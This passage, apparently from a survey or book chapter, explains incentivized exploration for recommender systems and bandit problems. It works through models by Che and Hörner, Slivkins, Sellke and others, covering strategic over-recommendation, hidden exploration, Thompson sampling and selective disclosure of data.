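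A small change in the lowest possible payoff of action 1 can determine whether anyone explores action 2. If that payoff were −0.1 in the example instead of −1, agent 2 could explore only if the first result were at most 0.1, and agent 3 only if it were at most about 0.71. This limit would rise with each agent, and agent 10 would explore after any of the remaining first results. If the lowest payoff were +0.1, nobody would try action 2, even in a population of millions. The planner would then have to offer something other than information to start exploration, and a small payment to the second agent would be enough.

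## Recommending a new product slightly more often than the evidence warrants

When Kremer and colleagues assume that results are certain, a single trial reveals what an action is worth. A platform may need many plays to learn that a new song is good, because most listeners leave no feedback and tastes differ. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies this slower kind of learning. In its model, agents decide whether to use one new product, and a planner decides how many of them to recruit as explorers at each moment. The planner recruits them by over-recommending the product, which Che and Hörner call "spam".

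### Two groups of viewers

Suppose a film is either good or bad. Watching it costs an agent c in time or money, and the agent gets a value of 1 from a good film and nothing from a bad one. The prior probability that the film is good, p₀, is below c, so nobody would watch it without further information. Two equally large groups of agents arrive one after the other. Before the first group arrives, the planner researches the film. If the film is good, the research confirms this with probability ρ₀. It never confirms a bad film, so a confirmation proves that the film is good, while the lack of one makes this somewhat less likely.

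With a prior of 0.45, a cost of 0.5 and a research success rate of 0.2, 450 out of 1,000 films are good, and the research confirms 90 of them. Of the 910 unconfirmed films, 360 are good, or about 40 percent. Under full disclosure, the first group watches only the 90 confirmed films.

The planner can instead recommend the confirmed films to everyone and each unconfirmed film to a randomly chosen share α of the first group. An agent who receives a recommendation cannot tell which kind it is. Watching the 90 confirmed films would gain an agent 90 × 0.5 = 45 in total. Watching all 910 unconfirmed films would gain 180 from the good ones and lose 275 from the bad ones, for a net loss of 95. The agent is willing to follow every recommendation as long as 95α is no more than 45, so the planner can recruit at most 47 percent of the group for an unconfirmed film. In general, the largest share is

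α̂ = (1 − c)ρ₀p₀ / [c(1 − ρ₀p₀) − p₀(1 − ρ₀)].

The numerator is the average gain from genuine recommendations, here 0.045 per film, and the denominator is the average loss from following all the others, here 0.095.

If the planner has no information of its own, ρ₀ is zero and so is the share, since there are no genuine recommendations for the others to be mixed with. Recommending every film to everyone also fails because, as in the coin example, such advice carries no information.

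If the planner recruits a share α of the first group to watch a good film that the research missed, it has probability α of learning that the film is good. Recruiting 47 percent of the first group therefore raises the chance that the planner can recommend a good film to the second group from 20 percent to 58 percent. The second group gets only truthful advice because no later group could benefit from its exploring.

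This is not automatically worth the cost. A recruit pays 0.5 for a film that is good with probability 0.396, and so loses 0.104 on average. Each recruit also produces an expected gain of 0.396 × 0.5 = 0.198 for the second group. If the planner gives the second group's payoffs a weight δ, recruiting pays when δ is above about 0.53. Che and Hörner state the condition in terms of the prior:

p₀ ≥ c / [(1 − ρ₀)(1 + δ)(1 − c) + c].

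With δ at 0.9, the right side is about 0.40, so the planner should recruit for films with priors between 0.40 and 0.5. Better research raises this threshold, because a film is probably bad if good research has failed to confirm it. Once the research detects almost half of all good films, no film with a prior below 0.5 is worth recruiting for.

### How recruitment grows

In the full model, agents arrive continuously, and news can come at any time. Only a good product produces good news, which reaches the planner at rate λ(ρ + α) when a share α of current agents use the product. λ measures how quickly use produces news, and ρ is background learning, which comes from the planner's research or from fans who need no persuading. A ρ of 0.2 means background learning produces news as fast as one in five agents using the product would.

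After good news, the planner recommends the product to everyone at once. Holding the news back would cost agents a good product and make recommendations less attractive. While no news comes, the planner's belief p that the product is good falls:

dp/dt = −λ(ρ + α)p(1 − p).

Agents do not see this belief, but they know the policy and can calculate it. They can also calculate g, the probability that good news has arrived by now. The planner's possible beliefs, 1 after news and p without it, must average to the prior, which gives g = (p₀ − p)/(1 − p). An agent who follows recommendations gains g(1 − c) from the genuine ones and loses (1 − g)α(c − p) from the others. Setting the two equal gives the largest share that the planner can recruit without news:

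α̂(p) = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)].

With p at 0.396, this is the same 47 percent as before. The share is zero at release, when p equals p₀, because every agent knows that no news can have arrived yet. As time passes without news, the product looks worse to the planner, so each recruit's expected loss grows. But agents also think it increasingly likely that news has come and that a recommendation is genuine. The second effect is stronger as long as the prior is below the cost, so the share keeps rising.

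The table continues the example with background learning of 0.2. Time is measured in months, where a month is the average time good news would take to arrive if everyone used a good product. The planner discounts future payoffs at 10 percent a month.

| Months since release | Planner's belief if no news has come | Probability that news has come | Share recruited without news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
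| 0.25 | 0.43 | 4% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 9% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 21% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 30% | 75% |
| 1.7 | 0.19 | 32% | 76%, then 0% |

### Why recruitment stops

Agents would still follow the advice after 1.7 months, but the planner no longer wants them to explore. One more trial costs the explorer c − p on average. With probability p the product is good, and the trial then reveals this at rate λ. All later agents together would gain (1 − c)/r from knowing it, where r is the discount rate. The planner has to reduce this gain by the factor r/(r + λρ), because background learning might have produced the news anyway. Recruiting is worthwhile as long as

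λp(1 − c) / (r + λρ) ≥ c − p.

The two sides are equal at a belief that Che and Hörner call p*, which is 0.1875 in the example. The planner recruits as many agents as the incentive constraint allows when the belief is above p*, and none when it is below.

A planner who could give orders would stop at the same belief, p*, because the loss and benefit from one more trial are the same under orders as under persuasion. Such a planner would have everyone use the product from the first day and would reach p* after 1.05 months, compared with 1.7 months under the recommendation policy and 6.3 months under full disclosure, which here provides only background learning. All agents' discounted payoffs are about 15 percent higher under the recommendation policy than under full disclosure, and would be about 19 percent higher under orders.

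During the recruiting phase, agents who follow the policy break even on average, so they would prefer full disclosure, as the early agents in Kremer and colleagues' model would. When results are certain, the average loss per agent from having to persuade agents vanishes as the population grows. Here, having to persuade them delays the discovery of a good product in real time, and a larger population at each moment does not remove the loss, because nobody can be persuaded at release.

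The easier case is when p₀ is above c, so agents would try the product unprompted. Full disclosure still fails, because agents stop too early, when the lack of news has lowered their belief to c. If the planner instead recommends the product to everyone, with or without news, agents have no reason to revise their belief. They keep using the product, and the planner can stop exactly at p*.

### What the planner's own research adds

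Background learning replaces some trials by agents and also makes recommendations credible. Credible recommendations let the planner recruit more agents, and their use of the product produces more news, which makes later recommendations more credible. In the example, doubling background learning from 0.2 to 0.4 shortens the recruiting phase from 1.7 months to about 1.0. For a planner who gives orders, the phase shortens by less, from 1.05 months to 0.64, because orders need no credibility. The planner also stops at a higher belief, 0.25, because background learning is now more likely to find a good product that agents have abandoned.

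Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, which hired musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. Their model also lets the planner choose how much of this research to do over time. In their numerical example, research is most intense at release, when agents are hardest to recruit and credibility has the longest time to build on itself. It then declines, but continues well after the last agent is recruited.

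Naive agents, who follow any recommendation, can replace the research. Suppose the planner has no research and 20 percent of agents are naive, but the planner cannot tell which. The best policy starts by recommending the product to everybody. The other agents ignore this recommendation, as they would a genuine one, but the naive agents try the product and may produce news. After about 0.3 months in the example, the planner could recruit more than 20 percent of agents with credible advice, so it switches to the restrained policy. Che and Hörner see a resemblance to the aggressive campaigns that accompany new shows and platforms. The policy harms the naive agents, who each lose c − p on average and, unlike the others, would have done better to disbelieve the advice.

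Agents are also easier to persuade to try a product when they do not know how long it has been available, like the drivers who do not know their exact place in line. If the product is likely to stay relevant for long enough, the planner can achieve as much by recommending it as by ordering agents to try it.

The timing changes if bad news arrives faster than good news, because the planner then grows more optimistic the longer no news arrives. If the product has a poor prior, the planner waits until it looks promising enough, then recommends it to as many agents as will follow the recommendation. Recommendations start later than they would if the planner could order agents to try the product, because the planner weighs waiting against the exploration that would follow, and that exploration is slower when agents must be persuaded.

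### Public campaigns

All of this assumes private recommendations, such as the list of songs that a platform shows to one listener. But everyone can see the ratings on Amazon or Yelp, and often past ratings too. When recommendations are public, a planner cannot recommend a product to just 47 percent of agents, because anyone who saw that the others had received no recommendation would know that there was no good news. Launching a public campaign on a fixed date also fails, because the chance that good news arrived at exactly that moment is negligible and agents would conclude that there was none.

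The planner can still start a campaign at a random time. An agent who sees the product recommended for the first time then has to weigh two explanations, that good news has just come or that the random date has. If no news comes, the probability that the campaign has started by time t can be at most

F(t) = p₀(1 − c)(1 − e^(−λρt)) / [(1 − p₀)c − p₀(1 − c)e^(−λρt)].

In the example, this is 30 percent after half a month and 45 percent after one month. Private advice would reach 48 and 68 percent of agents at those times. Once a campaign has begun, agents learn nothing new from its continuation, so later agents are as willing as the first to take part. The planner can then recruit everyone until the belief falls to p*. In 24 percent of the cases without news, however, the campaign never starts. Che and Hörner prove that learning is slower on average than with private advice, and that agents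 as a whole are worse off.

The problem disappears if agents can see only the current rating. To recruit one agent in seven, the planner divides each short period into seven parts and recommends the product during one of them, chosen at random. Agents who arrive during that part cannot tell why the rating is high.

### Agents with different tastes

Che and Hörner also consider a product that suits exactly one of two types of agent, with no background learning. If both types are willing to try it at the start, the planner can do as well as if it could order people to try the product. If the product seems unlikely to suit the larger group, only the smaller group will try it at first, so recruitment again starts small. If they report nothing, it becomes more likely that the product suits the larger group. Once that is likely enough, the planner widens recruitment by recommending the product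 to both types, and each type takes the recommendation as a sign that the planner has not found the product to be wrong for them.

*Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li, 2025) studies two products that may both be good, with agents who each lean towards one of them. Finding a single good product is no longer enough, because some agents would be happier with the other. Conclusive good news, as in Che and Hörner's model, is particularly harmful under full disclosure because a breakthrough for one product draws agents to it, and the other may never be tried enough to show whether it is good. Full disclosure comes close to the ideal only if learning is slow in a specific way (for example, when proof that a product is bad is rare) and initial beliefs and tastes are suitably balanced.

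A planner who controls the information needs much less. If each product would attract some agents at the outset, the planner can withhold all results for a long fixed period while agents follow their tastes and try both, then publish everything. Koh and Li prove that this comes arbitrarily close to agents learning about every good product. They judge the policy by its long-run outcome, so they don't count what agents lose while results are withheld.

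### When full transparency is the best policy

The planner's power depends less on how much agents' costs differ than on whether the planner can see those differences. If agents' past behaviour reveals who has a low cost, the planner can over-recommend more often to them and less often to the others. In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, an earlier version of the article, Che and Hörner (2015) consider the case where costs are hidden. Asking agents to state their costs does not help, because everyone would give whichever answer gets them more honest advice. The planner must therefore over-recommend at the same rate to everyone. If that rate is high, agents with high costs stop following recommendations and ignore the product even when it is known to be good.

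In an example with two hidden cost levels, the planner recruits only the low-cost agents and stops after 0.11 units of time, compared with 1.22 if costs were visible. If hidden costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the planner should not over-recommend. The share of agents who use the product then equals the probability they assign to its being good. Since these probabilities must average to the prior, the planner can get more agents to use an unproven product only by having fewer use a proven one.

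Suppose that the prior is 0.45 and that a lack of news has lowered the planner's belief to 0.40. Under full disclosure, 40 percent of agents use the product if there is no news, and all of them do if there is. If the planner recommends it in both cases, 45 percent use it. This raises use by 5 percentage points when there is no news and lowers it by 55 points when there is. Because news has arrived in only one case in twelve, the two changes cancel on average. Che and Hörner prove that full disclosure is optimal here. Agents with low costs try the product without extra encouragement, so some exploration still happens.

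In the second case, agents can choose when to ask for advice. In the two-group example, a member of the first group could wait and get the truthful advice that the second group receives. Let δ be both the weight on later payoffs and an agent's patience. When δ is 0.9, the option to wait reduces the share of the first group that the planner can recruit for an unconfirmed film from 47 percent to less than 2 percent. As δ approaches 1, this share goes to zero and full transparency becomes the best policy.

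With a continuous flow of agents, full transparency is optimal if background learning is fast enough, since waiting for it is then better than exploring. If it is slow, the best policy begins with a blackout, during which the planner says nothing even after good news. Agents wait until the blackout ends and then all ask for advice at once, and the planner recruits many of them in a burst. Recruitment then tapers off, because if it stopped suddenly, agents would gain by waiting for the truthful advice that followed. Recruits must also gain on average, or they would wait, so the planner can induce less exploration from them than from agents who have to decide on arrival.

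Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, study agents who would adopt a new technology immediately if they could not learn from others. The planner can delay evidence but cannot fake it. Its best policy is to publish bad news at once and hold good news until a set date. Agents who expect good news soon have a reason to wait, while bad news saves them from a mistake if it arrives before they invest. This policy leaves everyone better off than full disclosure. In Che and Hörner's main model, hiding good news never helps because agents cannot wait.

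### Whether a platform would keep to the policy

Che and Hörner assume a planner who wants agents to do well and must follow the announced policy. They think the first assumption is reasonable for a service funded by subscriptions, such as Netflix. They suggest that a platform can satisfy the second by limiting how many titles it recommends. Netflix once recommended ten films to a user, and Pandora's analysts needed about twenty minutes for each song, which limited how many it could promote. These limits would make excessive recommendations visible, but they don't show that either company over-recommends at the rate the theory prescribes.

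The other evidence for deliberate over-recommendation is also weak. The 2015 version says Google is known to reshuffle search results periodically, which gives unknown sites exposure. The published article presents this as a remedy that others have suggested. It also cites a finding that 60 percent of Amazon reviews give the top rating, but sellers have their own reasons to inflate ratings, and high ratings alone don't show that a platform is trying to encourage exploration.

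As before, a well-meaning planner that cannot commit gets no exploration. A planner that can commit but wants as much consumption as possible, perhaps because it earns a fee on each film, would follow nearly the same policy as the benevolent planner. According to Che and Hörner, however, it would never stop recruiting, unlike the benevolent planner, even when the product is almost certainly bad.

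Letting agents check recommendations for themselves may not protect them from such a planner. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) examines a platform that profits from promoting a risky product to consumers who can check its quality, some more easily than others. If the platform cannot commit to a recommendation policy, easier checking never leads to more false recommendations. If it can commit, easier checking may lead to more of them and leave consumers worse off. This can happen when some consumers are sophisticated and others naive. When checking becomes easier, some consumers who might have trusted a more honest platform check regardless, so the platform gains less from winning trust and has more reason to exploit those who still don't check.

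## Many actions and noisy results

The policies described so far deal with one or two actions, and mostly with results that are certain or news that is conclusive. But a restaurant guide lists hundreds of restaurants, and diners who order the same dish may disagree about it. Slivkins notes that the known solutions to problems like this are only approximate. Most build on a method that Mansour and colleagues introduced, in which the planner hides a few exploratory recommendations among many that are the best available advice.

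### Hiding exploration among good advice

In the simplest version, the planner recommends action 1 to the first N₀ agents to collect some results. For each later agent, the planner explores with a small probability ε, recommending whatever action a bandit algorithm picks next and passing the result back to that algorithm. Otherwise the planner exploits, recommending the action with the higher expected payoff given the data. The agent sees the recommendation but isn't told whether the planner is exploring or exploiting.

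The planner can use any bandit algorithm for the exploratory rounds. A simple one picks between the two actions at random until the confidence intervals around their average payoffs no longer overlap, and then always picks the better one.

How large ε can be depends on how useful the planner's data are to an agent. Let G be the amount by which action 2 looks better than action 1 given those data:

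G = E[μ₂ − μ₁ | the planner's data].

Let G⁺ equal G when G is positive and zero otherwise. Its average, E[G⁺], is what an agent would gain by switching from action 1 to action 2 whenever the data favour action 2. Slivkins proves that agents will follow every recommendation if

ε < E[G⁺] / 3.

The proof weighs the two reasons for which an agent might hear "take action 2". Exploitation contributes a gain of (1 − ε) × E[G⁺]. Exploration does the most harm if the bandit algorithm picks action 2 exactly when it looks worse. Since G averages m₂ − m₁, the average loss in those cases is E[G⁺] + m₁ − m₂. The gain is larger than the loss if

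ε < E[G⁺] / (2E[G⁺] + m₁ − m₂).

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the denominator is at most 3, which gives the simpler bound.

### How cautious the guarantee is

In the example where action 1's reward is 0.2 or 0.8 and action 2's average reward is 0.4, G is 0.2 half the time and −0.4 otherwise. So E[G⁺] is 0.1, and the guarantee allows exploration in about 3 percent of rounds. Yet the earlier coin-toss policy in effect explores half the time, and agents were willing to follow it.

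Most of this gap comes from the last step of the proof, which in the example replaces the denominator of 0.3 with 3 and lowers the bound from 33 percent to 3.3 percent. The rest comes from allowing for any bandit algorithm, including one that recommends action 2 only after a result of 0.8. A planner who always uses exploratory rounds to try action 2 does less harm, because half of these recommendations turn out to be good advice. Mansour and colleagues also give a bound for this narrower use. They divide agents into groups of L and have one randomly chosen member of each group try action 2. This is incentive-compatible if L is at least 1 + (m₁ − m₂)/E[G⁺], which is 2 in the example, so half of the agents can explore.

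Keeping to the general guarantee would delay learning considerably. After a first result of 0.8, about 30 agents would pass on average before one tried action 2. A policy designed for the example finishes exploring with the third agent. If the second agent follows the coin-toss rule, the third can try action 2 whenever it is still untried, because the third agent's expected gain from what the planner already knows, 0.18, exceeds the expected loss from exploring, 0.10.

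A general guarantee shows that some exploration is possible, but it may be a poor guide to how much. Its conservative exploration rate still helps a planner who is unsure what agents believe. If agents thought action 1's lower payoff was 0.25 instead of 0.2, the limit on exploration would fall to 37.5 percent, so they would stop following a planner who explored half the time but would still follow one who explored 3 percent of the time.

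### Why the bound keeps holding

The planner sets ε at the start and never has to lower it, because E[G⁺] cannot fall as data accumulate. New data may change the estimated gain in any one case where action 2 currently looks better, but the average across those cases is expected to stay the same, since a Bayesian cannot expect to revise an estimate in a particular direction. The planner can also use the new data to stop recommending action 2 where it now looks worse and start recommending it where it now looks better. Both changes raise the average gain. In the example, E[G⁺] doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 once the planner knows both payoffs.

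This average reflects the beliefs of an agent who has not seen the data. An agent will follow a recommendation to try action 2 even if the planner already knows that it is bad. The argument therefore depends on the planner keeping the data secret.

### What noise changes

When results are noisy, the planner needs more of them before agents have much reason to follow its recommendations. Suppose 0.2 and 0.8 are now the two possible chances that action 1 gives a payoff of 1 rather than 0. A single 0 could be bad luck, so it lowers the planner's estimate of action 1's average payoff only to 0.32.

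| Results of action 1 collected | E[G⁺] | Exploration under the general guarantee | Most exploration possible if the planner always tries action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 1.3% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.056 | 1.9% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.083 | 2.8% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 3.2% | 49% |
| no limit | 0.100 | 3.3% | 50% |

Noise delays exploration but does not prevent it. Slivkins shows that total regret is at most N₀ plus 1/ε times the bandit algorithm's regret over the exploratory rounds. If that algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds it runs, the bound for the whole population grows as √(T/ε). This is the same growth in T as when the planner can give orders, but at ε = 1/30 the bound is about five and a half times as large.

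The planner may want to learn something other than which action is best. Mansour and colleagues suggest that a planner might look for the worst actions so that a regulator can ban them. Agents who chose for themselves would soon avoid bad actions, leaving little data about them. With hidden exploration, the planner can use any algorithm it chooses, but it learns more slowly than that algorithm would on its own, by a constant factor that depends on the prior.

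### Which actions agents can be persuaded to try

If E[G⁺] is zero no matter how many results the planner collects from action 1, hidden exploration is impossible and every other method fails too. Agents can be persuaded to try action 2 if and only if some possible set of results from action 1 would make action 2 look better.

If such a set of results is possible, E[G⁺] is positive once the planner has collected enough results, so the planner can choose a positive ε. If no such set is possible, the earlier argument for noiseless results also applies to noisy ones. Until someone tries action 2, the planner has only results from action 1. None of these results makes action 2 look better than action 1, so no recommendation based on them can either. Every agent therefore takes action 1, assuming that indifferent agents also choose it.

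For independent payoffs, this is the familiar requirement that action 1 must have some chance of yielding less than m₂. When the payoffs are related, the condition can fail even if action 2 is often better. Suppose a restaurant adds a new dish. The usual dish is worth 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the cook. The new one is equally likely to be 0.2 better or 0.3 worse than the usual dish, regardless of the cook. Bad reviews of the usual dish lower a diner's opinion of both dishes by the same amount, so the new dish always looks worse by 0.05. Diners therefore never order it, however many reviews of the usual dish they read, although it is better half the time. The condition also fails for any other prior under which action 2 looks worse and μ₁ is independent of μ₁ − μ₂.

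*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) extends the condition to any number of actions with independent payoffs. Apart from some degenerate priors, agents can be persuaded to try an action if and only if each other action, taken separately, has some chance of a payoff below this action's prior mean. The planner can leave out the actions that don't meet this condition and explore the rest as before.

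### Adding more actions

An agent who hears "take action 5" must prefer it to every other action, including four that looked better at the start. Mansour and colleagues have the planner test the actions one at a time. The planner first collects k results from action 1. In the next group of L × k agents, k agents chosen at random try action 2, and the rest take action 1 or 2, whichever looks better on the results so far. The group after that tests action 3 in the same way, with most agents taking the best of the actions already tested. This continues until the planner has k results from every action.

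The groups must be large if a new action seldom looks like the best one. If each of ten earlier actions has an independent 50 percent chance of disappointing, all ten disappoint about once in a thousand cases. Mansour and colleagues found that the start-up loss can grow exponentially with the number of actions, and conjectured that this was unavoidable when agents must be persuaded. Their method also multiplies the bandit algorithm's regret by a factor that depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily large.

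### Thompson sampling

Sellke and Slivkins show that the planner can avoid this multiplication by using Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm from 1933. In each round, the algorithm draws one possible set of payoffs at random from the current beliefs and recommends the action that is best in that draw. It therefore recommends each action with the probability that the action is best. With K actions, its Bayesian regret is of order √(KT), the best possible rate in the worst case. It was also the first standard bandit algorithm shown to be incentive-compatible, whereas earlier incentive-compatible algorithms had been designed for that purpose.

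If all actions have the same prior mean and their payoffs are independent, agents will follow Thompson sampling's recommendations from the first round. A good result for an action raises both its expected payoff and the chance that the algorithm recommends it. The algorithm therefore tends to recommend an action when its expected payoff is high, and on average more data can only strengthen this tendency.

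If the prior means differ, Thompson sampling may fail at first. In the running example with deterministic payoffs, action 2 has a 40 percent chance of being better whether action 1 pays 0.2 or 0.8. After the first agent's result, Thompson sampling would recommend action 2 with probability 0.4 in both cases. The second agent would learn nothing about action 1 from the recommendation and would ignore it. Once the planner has also seen one result from action 2, the algorithm always recommends the better action.

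For noisy results and independent payoffs, Sellke and Slivkins prove that agents will follow Thompson sampling once the planner has at least

N = C × log(1/δ) / g²

results from each action. Here δ is the prior probability of being best for the action least likely to be so. The quantity g is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] over all pairs of actions, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. If the planner knew all the payoffs exactly, an agent would gain at least g on average by taking the recommended action instead of any given alternative. With N results per action, the planner's errors are of the order of 1/√N. Agents will follow once these errors are small compared with g.

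The planner must fix the time of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance. Suppose the planner instead switches as soon as there are enough data, and that if action 2 were good, the initial algorithm would still be running at a certain time and would recommend a different action then. An agent who is told to take action 2 at that time can infer that the switch has already happened and that action 2 is bad.

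### The price of collecting the first results

The need for incentives adds regret only during the initial stage, so it raises total regret by a fixed amount instead of multiplying it. Sellke and Slivkins shorten this stage by making the probability that someone has tried a new action grow by a fixed percentage at each step. This probability starts out tiny. If someone has tried the action and it did well, the planner can recommend it, which gives later agents a definite gain from following the advice. The planner uses up this gain by exploring a little more in the cases where no one has tried the action. Starting from one in a million and growing by 1 percent per step, the probability reaches certainty after about 1,390 steps. A planner who explored with a fixed probability of one in a million at each step would need a million steps on average.

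The tiny starting probability comes from the case in which all earlier actions give only zeros in their first few trials, so that the new action looks best. This case becomes exponentially rarer as the number of earlier actions grows. But the number of steps need not grow exponentially, because with compounding it depends only on the logarithm of the starting probability.

The conjecture about exponential growth is therefore right only for some priors. Suppose that all priors come from a fixed, finite list. If every action could pay more than the highest prior mean on the list, the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the number of actions. If some prior on the list does not allow an action to pay more than that mean, there are problems in which the number of rounds grows exponentially. Take a new action that cannot pay more than 0.6, and 20 others that each pay 0.5 or 0.9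 with equal chance. An agent will take the new action only if she prefers it to picking one of the others at random. The lower bound of Sellke and Slivkins then implies that at least 600 rounds are needed to guarantee even one trial of the new action. With 40 others, over 20,000 rounds are needed. The planner may reasonably leave such an action untried, since with 20 others it is best only if all of them pay 0.5, which happens about once in a million cases.

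Strong beliefs are a more serious obstacle. If agents' opinions of every action are as firm as if they rested on M past observations, and the prior means differ by a fixed amount, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with M. Doubling M therefore roughly squares the number of rounds. Agents who are already confident that an action is poor think it unlikely that the planner's data will favour it, so they expect to gain little from the advice.

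If agents know one action well, such as going to a famous restaurant, but have only vague ideas about the others, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the strength of their belief about the well-known action. Two well-known actions with different prior means are enough to make the number exponential again. These results are about the number of rounds, and Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether a planner could collect the same data with much less regret.

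The need for a special initial stage also depends on agents knowing their exact place in line. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) show in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* that some bandit algorithms need no such stage if each agent in a line of T is unsure of their place by somewhat more than √T positions, or more than a thousand in a line of a million. An agent who could be anywhere in such a stretch expects a recommendation of average quality for that stretch. If the algorithm has low regret over every long stretch, following the recommendation is nearly the agent's best choice. The result also requires agents to believe that every action has a reasonable chance of being best and that payoffs change slowly, if at all.

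### Actions that share features

Most of these results treat the actions' payoffs as unrelated, but a meal at one Thai restaurant gives some information about other Thai restaurants. In a linear problem, each action is a list of d numbers describing its features, and its payoff is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The weights are the same for every action, so the planner has to learn only d of them, however many actions there are.

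Sellke studied such problems in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023). According to *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025), he found that Thompson sampling again works after enough initial data, but that collecting these data can take a number of rounds exponential in d. This can happen when the set of available actions has corners, like a polygon, and agents initially prefer one of them. A little evidence about an unexplored feature does not change which corner agents prefer, so they keep choosing it and learn nothing more about that feature.

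Schiffer and Sellke show that the problem disappears if the available actions form a ball, which has no corners. With two features, the actions form a disc, and the best one points in the direction of the expected weights. Suppose that agents initially prefer actions that point along feature 1. Slight evidence about feature 2 tilts the best action slightly towards that feature. The planner recommends the tilted action, and agents accept because it is the best choice given what they learn from the recommendation. Their results contain a little more information about feature 2, which lets the planner double the tilt. If the first tilt is one part in a trillion, 40 doublings are enough to make it full-sized.

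The first tilt comes from cases where the planner's data about the features already explored cancel out. An agent who knows only that one of these cases has occurred has no reason to prefer any direction among those features, and is willing to try a new one. These cases can be exponentially rare, but each round doubles the tilt, so the total time grows only polynomially with d.

This is a large improvement in theory, but the guarantee is still weak in practice. The bound on the number of rounds grows at least as fast as the ninth power of d, which is a billion for ten features before any constants. The method also requires actions that the planner can adjust by tiny amounts, such as the dose of a drug, so it doesn't apply to a fixed list of restaurants. Schiffer and Sellke expect their approach to extend to other smooth sets, but that would still exclude such a list. Combining their method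 with the earlier results on Thompson sampling also slightly weakens the guarantee for agents, since an agent might do slightly better by ignoring the advice.

In combinatorial problems, an action consists of several parts. A menu of four courses with ten dishes each allows 10,000 meals, but there are only 40 dishes to learn about. Similarly, in sequential problems, each agent makes several decisions in a row. A treatment with ten visits and two options at each allows 1,024 plans, and many more if later choices can depend on earlier outcomes. Hidden exploration can use an algorithm designed for such problems, and can learn from separate ratings of each dish. But Slivkins notes that the approach does not scale to exponentially many actions or plans. He says his later work with Max Simchowitz solves this for sequential problems with a different technique.

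### Paying agents to explore

A planner who can pay agents can avoid many of these difficulties. *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) models a planner who pays agents to take actions they would otherwise avoid. Each agent chooses the action with the highest sum of expected payoff and payment, and the paper studies how much the planner must spend to achieve a given total payoff.

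In the 0.2/0.8 example, the planner could publish the first result and, if it was 0.8, pay the second agent 0.4 to try action 2. This would cost 0.2 on average and ensure that someone tried action 2 by the second round. In the restaurant example, where information cannot help, a payment of more than 0.05 would persuade a diner to order the new dish. Since the planner would hide nothing, agents would not have to trust a secret policy.

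Payments also have drawbacks. Mansour and colleagues point out that payments affect who takes part. A paid medical trial may attract poorer patients, and discounts attract customers who care most about price, so the results may not apply to everyone else. Money also doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome. And because people value money differently, the planner may not know how much to offer. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) adds these differences to the model.

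The planner can combine the two approaches by buying only the initial data and then relying on Thompson sampling. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to cover its first trials. If agents' beliefs are not too strong, the number of trials per restaurant, and therefore the fee, needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of restaurants. Schiffer and Sellke add that payments can also avoid the exponential sample complexity of linear problems, where regulation and ethics allow them.

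## Showing agents chosen parts of the evidence

A planner needs only to make recommendations when agents are ideal Bayesians, but agents must either trust those recommendations or study the planner's algorithm. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) study a planner who shows each agent the real choices and results of some earlier agents and gives no advice, so agents draw their own conclusions. The March 2026 revision puts more emphasis on this transparency and less on the planner's commitment.

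### Results selected in advance

Before the first agent arrives, the planner decides whose results each agent will see. It might choose to show agent 50 the results of agents 3, 17 and 20, whatever those turn out to be. Two properties of the selection let agents take the results at face value.

The selection is unbiased, because the planner makes it before any results exist and so cannot pick out reviews that flatter one action. It is also transitive, meaning that an agent who sees someone's result also sees everything that person saw. If Sₜ is the set of earlier agents whose results agent t sees, then

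s ∈ Sₜ implies Sₛ ⊂ Sₜ.

Suppose agent 20 chose action 2 after seeing ten bad results for action 1, and got no reward. If agent 50 knew only that choice and its result, it would have to guess what agent 20 had seen. If agent 50 also sees the ten results, it learns nothing more from the choice itself. Immorlica and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent forms the same beliefs from such data as it would if all the recorded choices had been fixed in advance. Agents therefore don't need to know who else sees what, or why the planner chose these results for them.

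### Why separate groups explore

Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 on 60 percent of tries and action 2 on 50 percent, and both give 0 otherwise. Agents judge each action by its average reward so far, expect 0.5 from an untried action, and choose action 1 if the two estimates are equal.

Under full disclosure, there is a 20 percent chance that the first agent gets 0 from action 1 and the second gets 1 from action 2. Action 1's average is then 0, while action 2's average always stays above 0 because it includes a success, so every later agent takes action 2. With a million agents, this possibility alone lowers the expected total reward by 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 20,000.

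The planner can use the same bad luck to encourage exploration by limiting who sees each bad result. Suppose the first 2,000 agents form 1,000 pairs, and the second member of each pair sees only the first member's result. In about 400 pairs, the first member gets 0 and the second tries action 2. Everyone after that sees all 2,000 results, about 1,600 from action 1 and 400 from action 2. The chance that action 2 still has the higher average is well under one in a thousand. The pairs lose about 40 in total reward, because about 400 people take an action that is worse by 0.1 on average.

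The simplest design in the paper by Immorlica and colleagues has two layers of agents. The first is split into small isolated groups, which they call focus groups, and each member sees the results of all earlier members of the same group. Agents in the second layer see everything. Immorlica and colleagues note that Dasaratha and He found similar silos helpful in a different model, where naive agents learn from one another over a network.

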